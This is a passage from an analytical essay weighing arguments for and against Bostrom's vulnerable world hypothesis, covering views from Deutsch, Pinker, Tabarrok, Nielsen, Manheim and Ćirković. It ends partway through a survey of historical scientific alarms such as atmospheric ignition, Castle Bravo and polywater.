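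If every draw from the urn carries the same risk, disaster becomes certain if people draw forever. This objection implies that the risk can fall instead. Suppose it starts at one in 10,000 and each white ball cuts it by a fixed proportion. If the cut is 0.1 per cent, the chance of never drawing a black ball is about 90 per cent, even over endless draws. If the cut is 0.01 per cent, the chance is only 37 per cent, and at 0.001 per cent disaster is again almost certain. Deutsch is therefore right that continued discovery need not mean eventual ruin, but he would need to show that knowledge removes dangers quickly enough, and he doesn't estimate the rate.

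Deutsch might reply that nobody could, because he holds that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in principle. Predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. He accepts a probability for an impact by an asteroid from the asteroid belt, because a good theory supports the calculation, but he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. This is a reasonable objection to made-up numbers, but it also means that Deutsch can't support Nielsen's hypothesis as stated, since "extremely unlikely" is a claim about odds. And if the results of fundamental research are unpredictable, nobody can know in advance that the protective ones will outweigh the dangerous ones.

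Deutsch's historical evidence is about ignorance. He says that several other human species could create explanations, and all of them are extinct. Every civilisation before the present one has also fallen, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, and that none fell because of too much science. Pinker, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, repeats Deutsch's example of people who froze to death on top of the materials for a fire because they didn't know how to light one. These cases support the view that ignorance is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about deliberate destruction by people with a great deal of knowledge, which is the danger Bostrom describes.

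### Why open societies might stay ahead

Deutsch told Walker that a few people could work on ways to destroy civilisation, but a great many could work on countermeasures. He thinks the "good guys" have a natural advantage and lose it only if they restrict themselves. He admits that they are not doing enough, for example against man-made pandemics.

He also thinks open societies are better at learning. He told Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that rapid progress depends on a "tradition of criticism", meaning institutions that let people find and correct mistakes. He said several societies tried to establish one, but only the European Enlightenment's lasted. A closed society suppresses the criticism it would need to invent quickly, so an open society should develop defences faster than its enemies develop weapons.

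This argument is plausible for rival states but applies poorly to recipes for ruin, because a person who follows a recipe doesn't have to invent anything. Members of a small sect in an open society can read that society's journals, buy its equipment and study at its universities, so they benefit from its tradition of criticism even if they would never tolerate criticism themselves.

In *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel put to Deutsch another objection, from the economist Tyler Cowen, that destroying things costs much less than building them and that weapons keep getting cheaper. Deutsch replied that people have grown safer throughout history. Plagues used to kill a third or half of a population, and a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out humanity at almost any time in the past two million years, whereas now "it will just mean higher taxation". He doubted that people could end civilisation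 today even if they tried, because some would survive and resolve never to let it happen again.

Deutsch's asteroid example is less reassuring than he makes it sound. He told Walker that the Earth might not have the spacecraft to stop an asteroid that arrived fast, or from outside the plane in which the planets orbit. More importantly, safety from asteroids doesn't answer a point about the price of bombs. Deutsch addressed that point more directly in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker hosted. He accepted that nuclear weapons take an ever smaller share of a country's wealth, but said that Enlightenment countries can deter hostile states with their own nuclear weapons, which gives the world decades to suppress those states. Eventually, he said, the world will have to solve the problem of spreading the Enlightenment to bad actors, "otherwise we're doomed".

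That is a large concession, because dangerous motives are part of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. If civilisation survives only by removing its most dangerous motives, it survives by partly leaving that condition, which Bostrom's hypothesis allows for. Deutsch would rather persuade people than watch them, and he told Walker that Bostrom's approach is a recipe for totalitarianism. But on this view, he disagrees with Bostrom as much about how to leave the condition as about whether civilisation needs to.

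The astronomer Martin Rees opposed Deutsch in a public debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015). A published summary describes Rees as an optimist about technology and a pessimist about politics. He can grant Deutsch that a solution exists for each danger and still doubt that governments will adopt it soon enough, or cooperate well enough for it to work.

Rees also has an argument that applies while the dispute is unresolved. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2021), he discusses economists who think that anyone who cares about people in the twenty-second century should pay "an insurance premium now" against the worst climate outcomes. He grants that the decision depends partly on how optimistic people are about technological fixes. The same reasoning would apply to recipes for ruin, since people insure against fires they don't expect. Deutsch could answer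 that slowing the growth of knowledge is a bad way to insure, because knowledge is what protects us. The two could therefore agree that we should insure against ruin and disagree only about how.

### From "soluble" to "solved in time"

Scott Aaronson notes in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* that Pinker opens the book with Deutsch's maxim that everything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. Concluding from this that the world is friendly takes at least three more steps, and the maxim by itself supports none of them.

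Knowledge can produce a defence only if one is possible, and no adequate defence is possible against a dominant recipe. The maxim also applies to weapons, so any recipe for ruin that nature permits is achievable given the right knowledge.

Even if a defence is possible, people have to find it before somebody uses the recipe. Deutsch's own examples include people who froze beside their firewood and civilisations that plague and famine destroyed. Their problems were soluble, but the solutions came too late for them.

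Finally, people have to use the defence. Once we know how to make a vaccine, we still have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Deutsch might count failures to do so as gaps in political or moral knowledge, which he treats as real knowledge too. That would preserve his principle, but the principle would then offer almost no reassurance, since any failure would count as a failure to know enough.

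Deutsch doesn't claim that civilisation will survive. He told Harris that "nothing is guaranteed" because the future is unpredictable, and that people can stabilise civilisation indefinitely, but he finds it plausible both that they will and that they won't. He considers it rational to fear that they won't, because without that fear people would not work hard enough to prevent failure. He said much the same to Patel about the urn, accepting that the very next ball could be black but rejecting the arguments that it will be.

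His position is thus a claim about what people can do and a recommendation about how to do it. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks ruin is inevitable, but it is weaker than the friendly world hypothesis. Someone could agree with all of it and still think the next century will be very dangerous.

### What destruction demands of the destroyer

Defences matter less if the people who want destruction can't achieve it. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) narrows the danger in steps: only some people want to commit mass murder, only some of those are competent to make an effective biological or cyber weapon, only some of the competent will succeed, and only some successes will end civilisation instead of causing a disaster "after which life goes on".

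Several conditions that are each rarely met can together make a civilisation-ending attack very unlikely, as some invented figures show. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 8,200 people, wants to commit mass murder. If one in a thousand of them is competent, one in ten of the competent succeeds, and one in a hundred successes ends civilisation, the expected number of civilisation-ending attacks is about 0.008.

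But the fractions depend on the technology. A recipe for ruin is by definition easy to follow and catastrophic when it works, so the fractions for competence and severity would both be close to one. With the other figures unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 820. That figure isn't a forecast, since a single successful attack would be enough to cause ruin. Pinker's argument explains why people are fairly safe when mass destruction is hard, but it doesn't show that they would remain safe if it became easy. Using his argument to support the friendly view would require a separate argument that mass destruction will stay hard.

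Pinker gives a reason to expect that. Speaking of AI in the dialogue Walker hosted, he said that more sophisticated systems need larger networks of people to create them. Those people work inside companies and other institutions with ordinary rules, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined.

The need for cooperation also makes secrecy difficult, although this inference is a reconstruction that Pinker doesn't spell out there. Conspirators struggle to keep a plot secret for the same reason that scientists struggle to keep a dangerous discovery quiet: each additional person who knows might reveal it. If each member of a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of fifty people has a 92 per cent chance of exposure. The chance falls to 23 per cent for a plot of five, and someone working alone has no accomplices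 who could reveal the plan. The difficulty of keeping a secret is therefore a strong obstacle to large projects but only a weak one to Bostrom's imagined team of five.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier takes the opposing view in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* He argues that as it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the group, and as the group gets larger, the chance that someone does it approaches certainty. The group now includes everyone on Earth, he adds, so safety depends on the least controlled person in the least controlled country. Deutsch guessed in the dialogue with Pinker that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. Even that rate would mean about 80 such people alive today. Pinker said in the same dialogue that he thought "we don't know" whether people with "white hats" would outwit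 a malevolent actor who used AI to engineer a virus.

In the same conversation he suggested that people may never find some recipes because nobody pays for the search. The atomic bomb took a vast investment, which the United States made because it feared a Nazi bomb. Perhaps the only reason some equally terrible weapons, such as artificial tsunamis or controlled storms, don't exist is that nobody started a Manhattan Project for them. Deutsch replied that even without the war, somebody would have learned by now that a bomb was possible, and that holding back would have caused only a finite delay.

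Pinker's suggestion is strongest for weapons with no peaceful use. It is weaker for dual-use knowledge, such as the virology behind gene therapy, because medical funding pays for most of the search for it.

Pinker also resists talk of doom because false alarms do harm. He blames the arms race of the 1960s on fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist, and notes that the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the possibility of a nuclear attack. He also recalls the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates. The world spent about $100 billion on it before 2000, yet countries that had hardly prepared came through without trouble. The harm done by false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence before acting on a frightening scenario, but it leaves open whether the danger is real.

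### Antidotes, and the speed of discovery

Tabarrok, unlike Pinker, is willing to assume that the urn contains black balls. He argues that open, rapid progress would still be the best policy if each black ball has an antidote. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives several antidotes for a man-made pandemic: cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system. Even if nuclear weapons were easy to make, there might be defenses such as blast-resistant buildings or transport good enough to let people live far apart. Greater wealth can also help by making precautions affordable.

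He assumes that a technologically mature world, which he takes to have every technology, would be stable, and that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. It follows that every black ball has something that disarms it. He also puts the ratio of black balls to white at no more than about one in 500 million, so he thinks there are almost certainly enough antidotes. But having far more white balls than black doesn't guarantee an antidote to each black one. There could be millions of inventions in farming and entertainment and still no defense against a particular pathogen.

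Tabarrok then argues for "wide" progress, in which many people draw at once, because there is no dangerous gap if the antidote comes out in the same handful as the black ball. The effect is small. With one black ball and one antidote among 1,000 balls, drawing one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance that the antidote comes first, and drawing 100 at a time raises the chance of safety only to about 55 per cent. The number of antidotes matters much more. With nine antidotes for a single black ball, the chance that at least one comes first is 90 per cent, even drawing one at a time. But with ten black balls and nine antidotes for each, the chance of getting through all ten safely falls to about 35 per cent. Restoring it to 90 per cent would take about 99 antidotes for each black ball.

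Faster technological progress also helps if a black ball doesn't destroy civilisation at once. Tabarrok points out that speeding everything up brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones, which shortens the time between a dangerous invention and the defence against it.

This works better for the time spent on research than for the time spent building factories, distributing equipment or agreeing on rules. Suppose civilisation has to pass through ten vulnerable periods, each with ten years of research and five of deployment, and a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster per year for each danger. It has about a 47 per cent chance of surviving them all. Doubling the speed of research alone raises that to 61 per cent. Instant research raises it to 78 per cent, with all the remaining risk coming from deployment. The calculation also assumes that faster research doesn't put the dangerous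 technology into more hands each year, which it might.

One of Tabarrok's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether they would feel confident that humanity would survive the year if all eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Someone could use a weapon long before anyone had built the defence, even though Tabarrok's assumption implies that such a world has no dangerous gaps, since every danger is discovered together with its antidote. The critic also objected that a mature civilisation need not have deployed every technology, and might be stable because it prevents people from making some of them.

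Tabarrok replied that an antidote, as he meant it, is by definition powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both appear together. This definition leaves open whether such antidotes exist, and he admitted that he couldn't prove they always do.

The critics also thought Tabarrok gave up on steering technology too soon. They argued that people can often guess well which technologies raise risk, and that where they can't, it seems odd to accelerate everything. Tabarrok agrees that individual scientists should avoid work that looks dangerous, but he objects to governments doing the choosing. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium, for example, would probably stop law-abiding companies that make reactor fuel and do little to stop North Korea. Governments also often fail to act even on what experts know. He notes that economists have criticised farm subsidies for centuries, but almost every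 country still has them.

That is a serious objection to badly designed controls, but it gives no reason to think the world is friendly. Tabarrok's clearest illustration is an urn with one black ball and one white antidote. He compares drawing both with drawing neither and stagnating until natural processes destroy the Earth. He argues that drawing has the higher expected value because survivors might have an almost unlimited future. But civilisation in this example has a 50 per cent chance of extinction, so one can accept his conclusion about progress and still think the world is that unfriendly.

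### Dangers that start small

The last argument in the friendly case is that people mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear, so safety measures develop alongside the capabilities that require them. This does not depend on anyone foreseeing a danger, and Nielsen calls it the best sceptical response to his own worries. Leaded petrol and climate change have tested this approach, but he thinks that for each such failure there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

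His examples of success are the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone case shows the conditions the method requires. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The damage was measurable and built up over years, so governments had time to act. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, which gave governments somebody to regulate, and substitutes were within reach.

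A recipe for ruin could lack all of these advantages. If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, the first use may be the disaster, with no smaller one to learn from. Bostrom's easy nuclear bombs would give a warning, because losing one city would alert everyone else, but nobody could control the ingredients. Institutions can adapt only if they get a warning they can survive and there is something they can feasibly control.

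A near miss or a laboratory accident may warn people before a catastrophe happens. Governments could then introduce the measures in Nielsen's version of the argument, which include controlling DNA synthesis machines, screening orders for dangerous viral sequences, and police and intelligence work. Deutsch would also allow some caution of this kind. When Patel asked about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, Deutsch disliked the idea of stopping it but said it might be reasonable to research laboratory security first. He agreed that a pause until laboratories were safe could be justified in principle. He called this a problem of scheduling, which is close to what others call differential technological development.

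Nielsen expects the method to keep working in the short term. He doubts it over the medium term, because it assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and the atomic bomb surprised even an expert in explosives. If discovery is mostly gradual, the argument is strong, and it has the advantage of describing what governments already do. It is weakest for sudden discoveries, which are also the most likely to yield a recipe that nobody has prepared for.

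Successful adaptation does not always support the friendly view. The Montreal Protocol worked under weak global governance, so it counts in favour of that view. But suppose a series of frightening attacks led states to build preventive policing that almost nobody could evade, and a world authority able to enforce it. Civilisation would have adapted and survived by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which is what Bostrom's hypothesis says a vulnerable world must do.

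## The case that vulnerability depends on what societies build

If institutions can adapt, the same discovery might ruin one society and be manageable in another. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen treats vulnerability as a spectrum and says a civilisation moves along it as its technology and institutions change. In 1900, he writes, the Great Powers could cause enormous mayhem, but humanity was not at risk of extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost.

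The comparison combines two trends: the worst possible harm grew between 1900 and 1960, and the price of doing great harm fell between 1960 and 2026, so more people might be able to do it. States hold far fewer nuclear warheads than they did in 1986, though by Nielsen's estimate they still have enough to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. A world can become somewhat safer from its governments while becoming more exposed to small groups, a change that cannot be seen on a single scale of vulnerability.

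### The vulnerable world problem

Nielsen renames the hypothesis the "vulnerable world problem". The problem is whether people can develop "ideas and institutions to guide exploration of the technology tree" so that civilisation avoids catastrophe. (The technology tree is a picture of inventions as branches, each growing out of earlier ones.)

Nielsen thinks institutions matter so much because he believes most possible technologies will never be found. He accepts that discoveries low in the technology tree may be nearly inevitable, sometimes even in their timing, but not those higher up, where there are too many designs to search. In his 2023 notes, he doubts that more computing power would change this, because the hardest search problems, known as NP-complete, will probably be too hard for any foreseeable computer. If people can reach only a tiny part of the tree, the laws, funding and habits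 that direct research determine which part.

This argument is stronger for elaborate technologies than for recipes for ruin. Some recipes may be simple enough to lie low in the tree, where Nielsen concedes that discovery is hard to avoid. The argument also counts individual designs, while the danger may come from a family of them. Even if nobody ever finds most designs in that family, someone may still find one. If millions of viruses could each cause a catastrophe, steering research away from one of them would do little to reduce the risk.

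Even if this objection is right and people will eventually develop every possible technology, they may still influence when each one arrives. The order matters, as it does with missiles and missile shields. Bostrom adds that the date determines the political conditions a technology arrives in, so delay has some value if civilisation is getting better at handling dangerous inventions.

### One pathogen in three populations

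Nielsen says he once thought that whether recipes for ruin exist depends only on physics and a civilisation's level of technology. He now thinks this is too simple, because it also depends on accidents of history, such as how well people's immune systems can already handle a pathogen.

A standard epidemic model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an infected person would pass a virus to three others if nobody were immune, and that it kills 20 per cent of the people it infects. If everyone mixes evenly, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches it satisfies *z* = *s*(1 − e^(−3*z*)), where *s* is the share still susceptible at the start. For a world of 8.2 billion people, the results are:

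| Already immune | Eventually infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 94 per cent | 1.5 billion (19 per cent) |
| Half | 29 per cent | 480 million (6 per cent) |
| 70 per cent | Very few, because the outbreak dies out | Very few |

With no immunity, the virus passes Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. With half the world immune, the outbreak would still be the deadliest event in history but would fall well short of the threshold. With 70 per cent immune, each case leads on average to only 0.9 new ones, so the outbreak fades. The virus and the method of making it are the same in all three worlds, but the method is plainly a recipe for ruin only in the world without immunity.

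However, this protection is narrow. Antibodies work against particular targets, so immunity can make one recipe harmless while leaving similar recipes as dangerous as before. Someone could engineer a virus that existing antibodies don't recognise.

Nielsen generalises the point with the writer Kevin Kelly's word "technium", meaning everything people have invented so far. He thinks the hypothesis is really about whether civilisation is likely to pass through a technium in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. Fire is dangerous by itself, but people have made it much less so by changing what surrounds it, through fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. By 2014, Nielsen notes, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, which was a little under 2 per cent of its GDP.

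He suggests, half-jokingly, that people could do the same for disease. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of what San Francisco property does. If biological disasters became frequent or severe enough, a rich society might be able to afford to secure its buildings generally. But a society might get fewer chances to learn from pandemics than cities got from centuries of survivable fires.

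### Collapse without a black ball

A society might also make itself vulnerable with inventions that are each harmless. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is practically certain. Manheim suggests adding this to Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability as a fifth, since an accumulation of white and grey balls is enough to produce it.

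His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its *N* components. If each component *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*)…(1 − *F_N*). Manheim uses farming to show how *N* grows. An old family farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the farm had a 6 per cent chance of failing. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips, internet access, remote servers, skilled operators and credit. With fifty such inputs, each with the same 2 per cent chance of failing, the farm's chance of failing is 64 per cent.

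Real farms do much better than that, because they can usually find substitutes. If each of the fifty inputs had an equally reliable and independent backup, the chance of failure would drop to about 2 per cent. Manheim worries that backups are often less independent than they look. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. He also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

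Competition doesn't correct this, he argues, because resilience is a public good. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it has little reason to pay to prevent the damage its failure would do to everyone else. Moderate spending on safety can even make the eventual failure worse, because it prevents the small breakdowns that would have revealed a weakness, and people go on building larger and more tightly connected systems on top of it. By the time something fails, they may have scrapped the old machines, and the workers who knew the old methods may have left. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes a current case of growing dependence, in which operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

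Manheim says his hypothesis would fail if new technology in all critical systems came to favour robustness over efficiency, if resources became so abundant that societies could easily make systems robust, or if people got good at finding weak points in advance. His argument that frequent breakdowns lead to collapse also requires that people have no simpler system to fall back on, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and that one failure either spreads to other systems or shares a cause with failures in them.

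That is a lot to assume, and the evidence is thinnest for failures on the scale of a civilisation. Manheim's examples include a shortage of car paint and an interruption to Salesforce, customer-management software whose failure briefly halted sales work in many industries, but these are nuisances. Interdependence also protects people. A self-sufficient village could starve when its harvest failed, while a modern country can import grain. Manheim also grants that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults, though only the faults they expected. His examples make a good case that fragility can build up unnoticed, but a much weaker case that collapse is inevitable.

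The weaker claim still matters for recipes for ruin, because fragility increases the damage from any shock. The virus in the table, which kills 6 per cent of the world's population, could kill many more people if power stations and food suppliers stopped working when their staff fell ill. Preventive policing would not reduce this danger, since nobody has to intend the breakdown. Manheim thinks global governance and some limits on technology could help, but he mainly recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

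### Mapping technologies, and making fewer enemies

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, also responded to Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for the journal that published Bostrom's paper. He proposes two policies in addition to Bostrom's and does not reject the hypothesis.

Ćirković first objects to Bostrom's metaphor of invention as drawing from an urn. If the draws are random, governments can only wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then police it. Ćirković would rather map the space of possible technologies beforehand and show what each depends on. Bostrom had dismissed a general renunciation of technology as "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing a car looks just as unpromising to a driver who knows only that it has tens of thousands of parts, yet mechanics do it daily with a rough mental map of what the main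 groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail.

The comparison is flawed because mechanics learned their map from cars that had already broken down. Ćirković relies partly on "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics permits before anyone can build it, but that can't cover physics nobody knows yet. No such map could have shown the atomic bomb in any detail before the discovery of fission. He answers the objection that the task is too complex by saying that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. His answer supports attempting the map but doesn't show that the result would be reliable. A detailed map of ruinous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build one. A coarse map that marked whole fields as more or less risky would be safer to publish, and might be enough for the people who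 decide what research to fund.

Ćirković's other proposal concerns the apocalyptic residual, which he thinks people wrongly treat as fixed. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. If he is right, the surveillance meant to catch such people could slide into a totalitarianism that produces more of them. He accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like Bostrom's surveillance might be necessary anyway.

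The mechanism is plausible, but the support for it comes from a novel and the scholarship on totalitarian ideology, neither of which estimates how large the effect is. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows within several factors of ten how destructive a new weapon would be, so a factor of two matters little. By the same reasoning, doubling the residual would add only a little risk. Repression would have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times over to cancel the benefit of effective policing, but a much smaller increase could easily do so if the policing worked badly.

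### Paying for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply the institutional view to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and by how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to depend only on making models behave well or on stopping their spread. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" among the defences and want it to become central.

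Nielsen's account of safety suggests why people would neglect protection against rare catastrophes. Markets supply safety well when customers notice a failure at once and suffer the harm themselves. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. Markets supply safety badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with polluted air. Protection against a rare catastrophe has both problems, which agrees with Manheim's point about firms.

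Resilience may be becoming less neglected. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* still describes the field as relatively neglected in philanthropy, and recommends it partly because one measure can protect against several threats, including ones unrelated to AI. But Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, presents resilience as the next major programme of the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to start with engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Jackson (2026), at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for putting resilience at the core of American AI strategy.

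Slow institutions delay harms that require large organisations, but when one person can follow a recipe for ruin, they mostly delay the defence. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as a starting point for asking how testing could become faster. In an engineered pandemic, the same trials would hold up the vaccine, while the person who released the virus would need no regulator's approval.

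### What remains of the crux

Bostrom's hypothesis and Nielsen's friendly alternative both hold institutions fixed at the semi-anarchic default condition, so the claim that vulnerability depends on institutions contradicts neither. The third position is useful because it draws attention to what societies can build without leaving that condition, such as vaccines, fire codes and spare factories. If enough such defenses would keep the risk low, and societies would build them, the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

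For ordinary recipes, then, the main question shifts from what nature contains to how much protection societies can build and how quickly. That is an improvement because nobody can count the technologies still undiscovered, whereas people can measure parts of the answer to the new question. These include how many people are immune to a virus, how many truly independent suppliers a hospital has, and how many months a new vaccine takes.

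This argument does not settle the original disagreement when it comes to dominant recipes. Immunity and building codes would not help against an easily made black hole, and today's weakly governed world has no reliable way to keep every laboratory from working towards one. Someone who thinks people are likely to find a dominant recipe still has Bostrom's reason to want far stronger institutions, while someone who thinks none exists can put more trust in resilience. Nielsen accepts that part of the problem still depends on nature. He keeps "how unsafe is reality?" as an approximate question, because the more easy and powerful technologies there are to find, the harder it is to explore without self-destruction.

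Even dominance may depend partly on the price of defence. Americans accept spending nearly 2 per cent of GDP on fire safety because fires are familiar to them. If protection against some recipe cost half of the world's output, a defence would exist in principle, but few governments would pay for it before the first attack.

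## Whether nature contains such recipes: evidence from physics and biology

Scientists have several times checked whether an experiment or a new substance could destroy the world. Those checks are the most direct evidence on Nielsen's question of how unsafe reality is. In physics and chemistry, every alarm so far has been false. Most of the dangers would also have been accidents with very expensive equipment, not recipes for ruin. Biologists have raised one alarm that is still unresolved.

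### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. The heat might make atomic nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The idea still alarmed Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

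Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in an August 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. A fire of this kind can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates over a range of temperatures.

To estimate how much energy the air would produce, they looked mainly at collisions between nitrogen nuclei, because the other main constituents of air are much more stable. Nobody had measured how often such collisions cause a reaction, so they assumed that every direct hit does. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts. Wherever they were unsure, they chose to exaggerate the danger.

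The main energy loss comes from electrons, which radiate when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the gas hot. Konopinski and colleagues found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees).

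No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The heated sphere would have to be about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would carry their energy out of anything smaller. By their estimate, heating it would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most 1 per cent would. In a volume that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy to the radiation passing through, which would stop the reaction.

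The three physicists still allowed a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, reached the same conclusion by a different route in a 1946 essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted in 2020. He reasoned that the material around a bomb would be much cooler than the centre of a star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions would therefore be rarer in that material than in stars, and even stars take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel.

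In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through a planet's air or oceans. They found that the Earth's air could not sustain the reaction under any circumstances. The oceans could sustain it only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and if something ignited them with the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT. This result is more reassuring than simply failing to find a danger, because it shows how far the Earth's actual conditions are from dangerous ones.

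Such calculations can't fully answer a worry that the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman raised with Bethe in 1946, before an underwater bomb test. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had "imagination enough" to foresee what might happen so far outside previous experience.

### A bomb two and a half times too strong

Eight years later, scientists at Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests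 in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, to be inert, but that it supplied much of the energy. Bostrom and Nielsen both give this explanation, as does *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on very unlikely catastrophes that uses Castle Bravo as its leading example of a faulty scientific model.

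Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that that explanation is false. It was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 in early 1954, and their figure for one of its main reactions rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. But when researchers at Los Alamos recalculated the test with modern codes, they found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented the bomb's materials under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

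Castle Bravo is still good evidence that excellent scientists can make a large mistake when the stakes are high, because the prediction was wrong whatever the cause. It is less useful for preventing the next such mistake, since seventy years later nobody is sure which step failed.

Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in calculating Castle Bravo's yield and not the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but luck probably mattered less than this implies. The bomb released 2.5 times the expected energy, an error larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the atmospheric calculation. However, the bomb's designers wanted the most likely yield, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski and colleagues chose assumptions that made ignition look as easy as possible. Their factor of 1.6 also applied only at temperatures that no bomb could produce, so the real margin was wider.

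### Polywater

The alarm that came closest to a recipe for ruin was about polywater, a substance that didn't exist. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a scientist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in a hair-thin glass tube and found an unusually dense liquid at the bottom. Boris Deryagin, a well-known chemist in Moscow, took up the work, and his team reported that the liquid froze at −40°C and boiled at around 200°C. Deryagin became convinced that it was the most stable form of water, which would mean that ordinary water touching it would eventually turn into it. In June 1969 a team that included the American chemist Ellis Lippincott reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance, and named it polywater.

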